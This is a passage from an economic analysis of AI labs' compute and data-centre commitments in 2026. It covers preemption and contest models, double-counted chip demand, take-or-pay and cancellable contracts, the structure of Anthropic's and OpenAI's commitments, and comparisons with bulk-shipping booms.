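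The region still has one grid connection, and the labs have wasted the money they spent to be early. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) reviews a large family of models with this result. In the basic version, two identical firms can enter a new market, and the first earns a monopoly profit until the second follows. Because each firm fears that the other will enter first, the first investment happens earlier, to the point where going first is worth no more than going second.

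Longer lead times make being first more valuable. Suppose a lab with a larger cluster earns an extra $10 billion a year until a rival matches it. If the rival could do so in a week, being first would be worth about $200 million. If the rival waits to see whether the cluster produces better models and then needs two years to build its own, being first would be worth $20 billion. The rival could instead order as soon as it hears of the first order and lose little time, but it would be spending billions before anyone knew whether the larger cluster was useful.

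*The Strategic Exercise of Options* (Grenadier, 1996) uses preemption to explain why developers sometimes put up buildings while demand is falling, and why this can be rational even though people often regard it as irrational overbuilding. In the model, two landlords own old buildings in the same area. Either can redevelop by giving up several years of rent, and a new building makes the other landlord's old one less profitable. While demand is high, neither gains much from going first, because the other would start redeveloping at once, so both may wait. If demand falls far enough, the second landlord would no longer follow immediately, so the first to build would have the only new building for some time. Both landlords foresee this and rush to build.

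OpenAI's situation in 2026 only weakly resembles the one Grenadier describes. Its commitments kept growing that year and its sales stalled in the autumn, but it may have signed for much of the increase before the stall. The labs had also been ordering about as much as they could finance, whereas Grenadier's landlords had been holding back while demand was strong. Still, his theory weakens the common argument that orders placed in a weakening market are enough by themselves to prove a planning error.

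Fear of a rival can also make firms wait longer. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two firms deciding when to start research on the same patent. Discoveries come at random, so a firm that starts second may still win. Starting first brings an advantage, but it also prompts the rival to start sooner. Under some conditions one firm goes ahead anyway, but under others both wait longer than a single firm without competitors would, because neither wants to prompt the other to start.

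Other models in Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues' survey also weaken the case for a rush. Firms are more likely to hold back together when profits are very uncertain. When firms don't know each other's costs, they invest earlier than they would alone, but not so early that they only break even. Adding a third firm delays the first investment, because the second firm hurries to get in before the third, which shortens the leader's time alone in the market. A lab with four serious competitors may therefore have less to gain from being first than a lab with one.

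In Weeds's model, firms hold back from investing only if each expects rivals to respond quickly when it moves first. Long lead times weaken that threat, unless rivals learn of new orders early and are willing to match them without seeing results. In any case, AI firms show little sign of holding back. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) puts the AI spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle planned for 2026 at roughly $700 billion.

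Long lead times may also help mistakes spread. In another of Grenadier's models, from 1999, each firm has some private information about what an investment is worth and treats other firms' investments as evidence of what they know. After a few firms have invested, the rest may ignore their own doubts and follow. A lab ordering AI data centres can see its rivals' orders years before it can tell whether those orders were profitable.

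### A contest for market share

Labs can also overspend without any advantage from going first, if much of their spending only moves customers from one lab to another. The standard model is the Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose *n* equal firms share a prize worth *V* in proportion to what they spend. If one firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *S*, its profit is

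*V* × *x* / (*x* + *S*) − *x*.

One more dollar of spending raises the firm's share of the prize by *V* × *S* / (*x* + *S*)² dollars. The firm should stop when this gain has fallen to one dollar. Since the firms are equal, *S* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*².

Together they spend *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*. If the prize is worth $100 billion a year, the results in billions of dollars are:

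| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Each firm's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two firms together spend half the value of the prize trying to win it, and five together spend 80 per cent. If all five halved their spending to $8 billion each, each would still have a fifth of the market, and its profit would triple to $12 billion. But if only four halved their spending, the fifth would do best by raising its spending to $24.6 billion, which would earn it a profit of $18.9 billion.

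Firms can sometimes keep spending down without an agreement, because each knows that the others will retaliate if it spends more. Lead time makes this harder by delaying retaliation. Suppose five labs are spending $8 billion each, and one secretly orders $24.6 billion of capacity. It earns $6.9 billion a year more than it did under restraint until the others respond by returning to $16 billion each, and $8 billion a year less after that. If the lab values next year's profit at 80 per cent of this year's, the secret order pays only if the response takes more than about three and a half years. A lab that expects the race to be over soon might value next year's profit at only 60 per cent of this year's. The order would then pay if the response took more than a year and a half, which is within the normal wait for a new data centre.

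Buntz (2026), in *The gunslinger's dilemma*, describes the AI companies' position in similar terms, without numbers. Each company spends heavily because falling behind looks worse than paying a lot to keep up with rivals. Buntz adds that chief executives have personal reasons to spend. If demand disappoints, a chief executive who spent heavily can say that everyone else did the same, but one who held back and missed a boom has no such excuse. An order placed to protect the executive rather than the company could be a planning error.

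In the Tullock contest, a lab often orders less when it expects its rivals to order more. With five labs, one that expects the other four to spend $49 billion in total spends $21 billion. If it expects them to spend $64 billion, it spends $16 billion, and if it expects $81 billion, it spends only $9 billion, because each dollar buys a smaller share as rivals spend more. Long lead times force labs to guess what their rivals will order, and in this model guesses that are too high would reduce total spending. It would also make sense for a lab to exaggerate its announcements so that its rivals order less.

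The answer changes if the best AI model takes most of the market. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* models firms competing for rewards that go to the most extreme performers. For a wide range of assumptions, the firms invest as much as they can afford, and most of them never earn it back. The model was designed for people choosing how much education to get, so it applies to AI labs by analogy. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, that AI would not be anything close to a winner-take-all market.

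Contests don't always use up most of the prize, either. According to a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), if doubling a firm's effort costs four times as much, the share of the prize that the firms spend falls by half, to 40 per cent for five firms. Firms that fall behind may also give up. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discouragement often keeps total spending below the value of the prize when firms compete over many rounds. Volatility has the opposite effect, because a firm that is behind could still take the lead. AI looks volatile, given how far business spending swung between OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026, so neither company has had much reason to give up.

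The contest model's biggest weakness is its fixed prize. *Search Contests* (2026), which studies firms searching for the best design, fixes the prize deliberately to isolate the effect of competition. It notes that the prize is not fixed for AI labs, because a lab's earnings depend on how good its result is and more than one lab can profit. Compute also serves customers who would otherwise go without, and the knowledge it produces stays useful whichever lab is ahead.

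Suppose half of every dollar comes back to the lab in this way, whatever its rivals do. A dollar of compute then costs the lab 50 cents, so it spends twice as much. Five labs would together spend $160 billion a year competing for a prize of $100 billion, but $80 billion of that comes back, so the contest wastes $80 billion, the same as before. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to how much the labs waste. Some of the remaining $80 billion is profit for Nvidia and other suppliers, which the labs lose but society does not.

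### Padded and duplicate orders

When a supplier can't fill every order, buyers have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose two labs each need 100,000 chips, and a supplier that has only 120,000 divides them in proportion to orders. If both labs order what they need, each gets 60,000. If one orders 150,000, it gets 72,000 and the other gets 48,000. The other lab then pads its order too, and both are back to 60,000. But the supplier now has orders for 300,000 chips from customers who need 200,000. If it pads its own memory order in the same proportion, it will order enough memory for 450,000 chips.

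This is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand lead to increasingly large changes in orders further up the supply chain. Long lead times cause a similar swing even when nobody pads their orders. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 racks a quarter and orders them eight quarters ahead, so it always has 800 on order. If its needs rise to 120 a quarter and it expects them to stay there, it should have 960 on order. It therefore orders 280 racks that quarter, 120 to meet the new rate plus 160 to top up the queue, and then goes back to 120. A supplier that mistook the 280 for a trend would build far too many factories. With a lead time of two quarters, the peak would have been only 160.

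The shortages of 2026 gave buyers a reason to pad their orders. Samsung had sold all of its high-bandwidth memory for 2027, and SK hynix was booked through 2029, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. It is much harder to tell how many buyers did pad. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* put the memory shortfall at only 1 to 2 per cent of demand in 2026. A buyer that gets 98 per cent of its order has little need to pad, although the measured demand could include padding. High prices also discourage padding. In Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026), Altman guessed that the price of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, had risen five- to sevenfold. When suppliers raise prices instead of rationing, extra orders cost the buyer money, so padding is safe only if the buyer can cancel the order or resell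 the chips.

Suppliers can count the same demand twice even if no lab orders more chips than it needs. Altman warned of this in November 2026 at a conference held by the news outlet Semafor. He said there were now many chipmakers, and many of them expected to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. He said they were all talking to the same supply chain, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips" (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). Altman still expected demand for computing to grow in the long run, but he doubted that supply and demand would match over shorter periods.

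In a longer version of his remarks, in 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), he explains what had changed. For a long time the industry had essentially one supplier of AI chips, so companies further up the chain could plan their capacity by asking labs like OpenAI what they expected to need, and this gave them a fair idea of total demand. With several chipmakers, the same method counts the same lab several times. If a lab needs six gigawatts of chips in 2028 and three chipmakers each expect to supply four gigawatts, the memory makers will hear of demand for twelve.

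Long lead times make this double counting expensive. Chipmakers have to reserve memory and factory capacity before labs have chosen which of them to buy from, and new factories take years to build. If labs could choose first and factories could respond within weeks, the double counting would disappear before anyone built anything.

The suppliers' statements are consistent with Altman's account. Nvidia said in August that OpenAI had committed to large deployments of its equipment through 2030, which Duprey puts at about 12 gigawatts. AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2027, and its first large AI racks are running work for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The memory maker Micron had commitments for more than three-quarters of its shipments for the 2027 financial year. Coherent, which makes optical components, was almost fully booked for 2027 and taking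 orders for 2028. But these companies' order books would also be full if the demand were entirely real, so they can't settle whether Altman is right.

OpenAI helped to create the confusion. In 2025 it announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD that added up to more than 30 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Oracle supplies data centres and the other three supply chips for them, so the total may count some capacity twice.

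Altman also had his own reasons to speak, since a customer who points out that it need not buy everything from any one supplier can bargain better over prices. Amprazis (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that on 31 October he had given the same analysis to about 50 heads of Samsung companies in South Korea. Yet at the Semafor conference he also complained that the world had built too little memory capacity. Both statements can be true, since there can be a shortage now and a surplus when the new factories open, but a buyer benefits from making both.

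Samsung replied on 18 November that it saw no bubble, and pointed out that neoclouds made up only 8 per cent of the market. This reply addresses the worry that heavily indebted customers might fail to pay, but not whether several chipmakers have reserved Samsung's memory to serve the same lab.

Any surplus from duplicate planning would belong to the chip and memory makers, and labs would benefit from lower prices. But labs that had already bought at the old prices would be worse off, because their competitors could now buy the same capacity for less.

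### When competition leaves too little capacity

Labs may build more capacity than is best for them and still build less than is best for society. In the example where each gigawatt earns 12 − *Q* billion dollars a year, the labs' joint profit is highest with 6 gigawatts. They build 8 if they order at the same time and 9 if one succeeds in discouraging the other from ordering as much. But customers are willing to pay more than each gigawatt costs, up to the twelfth. If their payments reflect the full benefits, and nobody else suffers from pollution, higher electricity bills or less careful testing, the best total for society is 12. The labs build that much only when each tries to discourage the other, and then neither makes a profit.

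Private investment can also fall short because labs don't collect all the benefits of their research. If one lab spends $10 billion discovering a better training method and its rivals learn it within months, they benefit without paying. A lab might even prefer to let a rival go first. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe models in which a firm that waits can learn from the leader's results, and each firm waits for the other to invest when that advantage outweighs the benefits of leading. They also discuss work by Robin Mason and Helen Weeds in which the leader may gain from a second firm's entry, for example because a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A second firm that ignores this benefit to the leader has too little reason to invest.

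AI labs are collectively building too much only if most of the revenue from new capacity would come from customers who already had a good alternative. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls the cloud companies' spending partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with labs. Such spending can be necessary for each company and still earn poor returns. Labs are building too little only if new capacity would serve mainly people who would otherwise go without, or produce research that others can use.

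Suppose a new gigawatt costs a lab $10 billion a year and brings in $30 billion. If two-thirds of that revenue would otherwise have gone to rivals whose costs are already fixed, the labs together gain $10 billion of new revenue, which just covers the cost. If the share taken from rivals is higher, the order makes the labs poorer as a group, although it may still be good for customers.

This share has probably changed during 2026. In April, when Anthropic was short of chips, an extra gigawatt there would have served many people who were waiting. By the autumn, some customers were switching back and forth between the two labs, so extra capacity at either would have taken more of its revenue from the other. Some new capacity would still have reached people without a service, since Meta was still holding back the worldwide launch of Muse.

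## Choosing the contract: who pays if the forecast is wrong

Two labs that each order a gigawatt of computing capacity on the same forecast can lose very different amounts if demand falls short. Each lab's loss depends on how long it has promised to pay and whether a supplier or lender has agreed to share the loss.

### What the buyer promises

An order can go wrong because demand falls short or because the capacity arrives late. Contracts usually treat these risks separately.

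| Form of commitment | If demand falls short | If capacity is late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owning chips and buildings | The owner loses whatever it can't recover through resale or other uses | The owner bears the cost |
| Long lease | The tenant owes rent until the lease ends | Rent normally starts on delivery, but the tenant goes without |
| Take-or-pay cloud contract | The customer owes the agreed minimum | The cloud company pays for the delay, and the customer may be able to leave |
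| Short-notice rental | The customer leaves and the owner looks for another | Little risk, since the capacity usually exists already |
| Phased order with exit points | The customer may be able to decline later phases | The customer may be able to drop phases that miss their dates |

Ownership suits companies with plenty of cash. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* points out that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are wealthy and have credit histories, while younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others to build for them.

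Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are take-or-pay. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, according to Mint's *Explained*, and must pay the difference if it spends less.

A lab should be willing to pay more for a contract it can end early. Suppose it needs a gigawatt for five years, but there is a 30 per cent chance that its customers disappear after the first year. A take-or-pay contract at $10 billion a year costs $50 billion whether or not they do. A contract the lab can end with 90 days' notice would last either five years or a year and a quarter. That averages 3.9 years, so the lab could pay up to $12.9 billion a year and be no worse off on average. If it could sublet unused capacity at half price, the option to end early would be worth less, and the most it should pay would fall to about $11.5 billion a year.

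Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on the cost of extra short-term computing capacity and on non-cash accounting expenses, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

Phased contracts shift part of the construction risk to the supplier. Nscale, a neocloud, can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Anthropic's contract with Lambda, another neocloud, is worth about $41.3 billion, but Tom's Hardware notes that either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building in time.

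A lab can also commit to the building and the chips separately. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, partners provide land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips itself. This suits their different lifetimes, because a lab can keep a building for 20 years and replace the chips several times. But the lab also takes on more of the risk of a mismatch, and may end up paying for chips that have no building.

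### Why Anthropic's totals differ

Between September and November 2026, news outlets gave several totals for Anthropic's commitments.

| Date | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September | $518 billion | Six partners, over about a decade |
| 26 October | $782–807 billion | Contracts named in the public prospectus, including estimates |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases through 2045 |
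| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same measure, updated |

The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw. The total consists of $161.2 billion for chips leased through Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI subsidiary, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic said that about 80 per cent of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts add up to $414 billion, which is also about 80 per cent of the total.

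Anthropic's public prospectus of 26 October left the company's own total blank, so journalists added up the contracts. Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion, and *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, gave the same upper figure. About $86 billion of the increase came from Nscale and Lambda, and another $53 billion from larger deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google. The remaining $125 billion to $150 billion was an estimate for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031, for which Anthropic had no fixed price.

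Fortune added the same estimate to a different group of agreements and got only $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion also includes leases on facilities that have not opened, but it leaves out agreements without a fixed price, which Anthropic now expected to cost a further $150 billion to $175 billion. Without the unpriced chips, the October tally comes to $657 billion, so about $240 billion of the November total must come from contracts that the journalists could not count, or from later changes. The rise from $518 billion to $895.4 billion therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic ordered $377 billion of new capacity in five weeks.

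### How much is due, and how firmly

Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic can afford that, because its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its share sale in November then raised about another $81 billion.

The years after that are harder to cover. Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of $116 billion a year from October 2027. Compute and infrastructure took 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). To keep to that share, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. The contracts signed so far average $30 billion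 a year from 2031 to 2045, and much of that is probably for buildings, since the Broadcom chip leases last five years.

Anthropic told investors that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions that suppliers must meet first, such as obtaining finance, buildings or permits. The other 76 per cent looks firm, although Anthropic can leave some of those contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them. Nearly all of the first year's payments are firm, with only $4.3 billion subject to those rights or conditions.

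That $4.3 billion is too small to include all the SpaceX payments that Anthropic could avoid. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion through May 2029, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power*. By October, amendments had raised the full rate to about $3.1 billion a month and the maximum total to $120.5 billion. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the contracts could therefore end in late April and late June.

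At the full rate, payments from July to September 2027 alone would exceed $9 billion. Anthropic must therefore have either left some of its avoidable SpaceX payments out of the total or counted them in the 76 per cent that looks firm, in which case the share that is really firm is lower. If both contracts ended at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay SpaceX at most about $22 billion between December 2026 and the end of June 2027, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

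The notice clause protects Anthropic if demand falls but leaves it exposed if demand rises. SpaceX can also leave, and Anthropic might then have three months to replace capacity that would take one to three years to build. In November an unconfirmed note from an analysts' meeting suggested that the contract would end by mid-2027. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. SpaceX also has a reason to keep the deal. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

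### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion, $600 billion and $750 billion

Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras*. By April 2026 OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. In December Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had signed up for about $750 billion by the end of the decade.

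The two figures in the first drop probably measure different things, so the $800 billion difference doesn't necessarily mean that orders were cancelled. Altman's $1.4 trillion comes to $47 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion to build one. A tenant instead pays rent over the life of the contract, and much of the rent on sites that open in 2029 or 2030 would fall after 2030. In April, OpenAI also kept its target of 30 gigawatts.

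OpenAI's signed contracts grew while the plan shrank. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts in November, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The count uses face values and includes some maximums, so OpenAI may owe less. Outsiders can estimate how much of its commitments Anthropic could get out of, but they can't do this for OpenAI because it has published no prospectus and most of its exit terms are unknown.

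Anthropic's headline total is larger than OpenAI's but runs 15 years longer. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, based on its updated figures, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI has committed about two-thirds more over roughly the same period, with a smaller run-rate.

Single deals need the same care. In August 2026, Deutscher reported one lease under the headline *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) described the same site in Pike County, Ohio, as having "up to roughly 8 gigawatts" of computing capacity, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028. A competitor planning for 2028 should count on 800 megawatts and treat the rest as a possibility.

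A cloud provider's investment in its customer can also be conditional. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and could invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon can choose not to invest the additional $20 billion, but Anthropic has to pay its $110 billion minimum.

### Lenders, chipmakers and circular finance

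Under a lease, the landlord still has to find the money for the chips. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Many lenders would therefore want a financially stronger company to guarantee the landlord's loan.

Under a $63 billion deal of October 2026, Anthropic leases chips from a separate firm that owns them. If Anthropic stops paying rent, Broadcom has agreed to cover any shortfall between the price the equipment fetches and 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

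Suppose Anthropic defaults with $59 billion outstanding, and lenders recover nothing from Anthropic itself. Broadcom's guarantee covers the difference if the chips sell for less than $42.8 billion. If they sell for $50 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the lenders lose $9 billion. If they sell for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $22.8 billion and the lenders lose $16.2 billion. If the chips are worthless, the lenders still lose $16.2 billion, and Broadcom pays about $43 billion, the reported maximum.

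Lenders also divide the risk among themselves. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes an earlier deal of roughly $36 billion, which Apollo and Blackstone offered to investors in three classes of debt. Broadcom supported the value of the two senior classes, worth about $31 billion, while the junior class of $4.5 billion would be repaid last.

Keeping this debt in a separate company protects Anthropic's balance sheet more than its cash, because Anthropic still owes the rent even though it has not borrowed the money.

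The guarantee is also most likely to cost Broadcom money at the worst time. If Anthropic defaults because demand for AI has collapsed, used chips will be cheap and Broadcom's other customers will be ordering less. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's, because fewer customers use them.

Broadcom may also lend Anthropic some of the rent. Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can cover eligible lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85 per cent of the share price, so $100 of debt buys about $118 of shares. On the full $42 billion, annual interest would rise from $3.8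 billion to $5.5 billion. This borrowing is expensive, but it could keep Anthropic solvent if revenue arrived a year late, which is the case Amodei feared most.

Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier gives money to a customer who spends it on the supplier's products. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, has an option to invest another $20 billion and has agreed to lend up to $15 billion as capacity reaches set milestones. Even if Amazon provided all $48 billion and Anthropic spent every dollar at Amazon, that would cover only 44 per cent of the $110 billion minimum. Most of the money has to come from customers or other investors, so the arrangement is only partly circular. But 44 per cent is enough to make Amazon's order book a poor independent measure of demand. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both a customer and an investment.

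More suppliers are now exposed in this way. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to expand its compute reliably.

Neoclouds are in a weaker position than Amazon or Broadcom. They often have to borrow and build before a lab pays them anything, and a lender's confidence depends on the lab's credit as well as the neocloud's. Anthropic warns investors that some suppliers rely on outside finance to buy chips and develop sites, and that its capacity could be late, reduced or never delivered if those suppliers can't raise the money. A take-or-pay contract therefore doesn't guarantee that the lab will get its chips. One remedy is to bring in a bank. Forkast describes a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan that moved the credit risk of Volta, a seven-month-old start-up, onto established financial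 institutions.

Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, told Observer that infrastructure companies were the "biggest guaranteed winners" from Anthropic's spending. That is a fair description of Google, which is owed a large minimum payment and has other uses for its data centres, but not of SpaceX, whose customer can leave in 2027, or Broadcom, which has guaranteed its customer's debts.

### Why suppliers ask for money first

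The companies furthest up the supply chain have the longest-lived assets, but their customers often commit for the shortest periods. Suppose a memory maker is considering a factory that costs $20 billion and would earn $4 billion a year while the boom lasts. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the boom lasts three years and a 30 per cent chance that it lasts eight. The factory would earn $18 billion on average, so the memory maker expects to lose $2 billion and doesn't build.

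Now suppose labs would make $6 billion a year from the factory's memory after paying for it, or $27 billion over the same average of 4.5 years. The factory is a good investment for the labs and the memory maker together, but the memory maker would bear the loss if the boom ended early. A non-refundable prepayment of $3 billion would solve the problem. So would a promise to buy the memory for at least five years, since the factory would then recover its cost even in a short boom.

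This is the main argument that suppliers' caution leads to underbuilding. Altman's complaint that the world had built too little memory capacity is consistent with it. Prepayment could fix the shortage, but each lab would rather let a competitor pay, because a new factory also lowers prices for everyone else. Labs are more willing to prepay when the money secures a particular machine or a place in the queue. GE Vernova could therefore collect more than half the price of the equipment for SoftBank's Ohio project well before most of that equipment ships.

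Suppliers also have good reasons to be cautious. Asking for prepayment is a good way to find out which orders are real, because if several chipmakers each expect to supply the same lab, it is unlikely to prepay all of them. High memory prices don't prove that suppliers are too cautious. Suppliers profit from a shortage, so they may expand slowly to protect their margins even when they are confident about demand.

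### Changing the plan after signing

Resale is the easiest way to deal with a surplus while other companies are short of chips. SpaceX told its investors that renting Colossus capacity to Anthropic let it earn money from idle computing resources, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 与 SpaceX 签署最高 845 亿美元算力协议*. SpaceX was lucky to have spare chips in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic could not serve all its customers.

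The same contract shows that renegotiation can increase an order. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX amended their agreements until the full monthly payment was two and a half times the original. The right to leave may have made this easier, since neither side was making a long commitment.

Delay often comes from the supplier, as at Oracle's site in New Mexico. A customer whose rent starts on delivery pays no rent during the delay, but has to find capacity elsewhere if it needed the site.

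Anthropic has negotiated the right to cancel for late delivery in several contracts. It can leave Nscale or Lambda if they miss certain delivery targets, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. When a supplier misses such a deadline, Anthropic can wait if demand is strong or cancel if demand has fallen. Because large sites often run late, a contract that lawyers call non-cancellable may be much less firm than that term suggests, and the neocloud can end up carrying the risk of weak demand.

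### Public guarantees

Governments could take on some of this risk by guaranteeing loans or promising to buy unused capacity. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal backstop could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon withdrew the remark. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

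The usual objection to a government guarantee is that a company orders more when taxpayers bear the loss. With a two-year lead time, the low-margin company in the newsvendor example should order 0.59 times median demand. If the government covered 80 per cent of its loss on unsold capacity, the critical ratio would rise from 0.23 to 0.6, and the company would do best to order 1.2 times the median, about twice as much, with no change in demand.

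Broadcom's guarantee also encourages larger orders, but Broadcom chose the customer, profits from the chips and loses its own money if it is wrong. A government could copy part of this by charging a fee or taking shares, and by leaving the company with enough of any loss to make it careful.

Altman's distinction between factories and data centres makes some economic sense. In the memory example, suppose the government promised to cover half of the $8 billion loss from a short boom. The memory maker would then expect to gain $0.8 billion, so it would build, and the government would pay $2.8 billion on average. That could be worthwhile if the wider benefits were as large as in the example. The case for supporting AI chips is weaker, because they lose value within a few years and labs already have strong reasons to order them. Even for factories, officials would have to work out whether a supplier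 is holding back because its contracts are too short or because it rightly doubts the demand.

A government can also encourage overbuilding without promising anything. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system. If lenders believe that the government could not let a company such as Broadcom fail, they will charge too little for the risk, regardless of what OpenAI says it wants.

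## What earlier build-outs with long lead times show

In theory, a long lead time can increase or reduce orders, depending on margins, contracts and rivals. Shipowners, property developers, telecoms companies, railway investors and military planners have had to commit money years ahead, and researchers have compared what they ordered with what happened next.

### Bulk ships

Dry bulk ships carry cargoes such as grain, coal and iron ore. Buyers wait about two years for a new one, and longer when shipyards are busy. Ownership is spread across many companies, and the ships sail wherever customers hire them to go.

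*A Maritime Mind* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the economist Myrto Kalouptsidi found shipowners "ecstatic" and all buying ships when she began interviewing them shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. The Baltic Dry Index, the benchmark for bulk freight rates, had quadrupled in two years. In late 2008 it fell by more than 90 per cent, but shipyards kept delivering ships ordered during the boom for years afterwards.

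Kalouptsidi's own research suggests that long lead times reduce investment in ships, although this case seems to show them causing overbuilding. The buyer of a second-hand ship gets it at once, so its price reflects what the market expects the ship to earn over the rest of its life. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, used these prices to estimate what ships are worth in different market conditions. She then simulated the industry under three conditions: actual construction times, which lengthen in booms; constant construction times; and no construction delay. As the delays disappeared, prices fell and investment became higher and more volatile. An earlier version, *Time to Build and Shipping Prices* (2011), also found that the customers who ship goods would be better off.

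Construction lags reduced investment in ships. An owner who has to wait two years for a ship has little reason to order one for a boom that may last one year, but would buy one if it could be delivered immediately.

In April 2025 the average wait for a new bulk carrier passed two and a half years, the longest in seven years, because shipyards were giving priority to more profitable container ships. The shipbroker Ifchor Galbraiths, in *Average lead time for new bulk carrier orders have risen at 7-years* (2025), listed the wait, high prices and doubts about future fuels among the things putting buyers off. Campello, Kankanhalli and Kim found in *Delayed Creative Destruction* (2021) that shipping companies also order fewer new ships when uncertainty rises. In theory, uncertainty can speed up investment when construction takes a long time, but that doesn't seem to be the usual result in shipping.

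Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, compared ship earnings, second-hand prices and orders with the returns owners later made. When earnings were high, owners paid more for used ships and ordered more new ones, and their later returns were poor.

Greenwood and Hanson argue that this pattern arises because shipowners expect a surge in demand to last longer than it does and don't fully allow for the ships their competitors are ordering in response.

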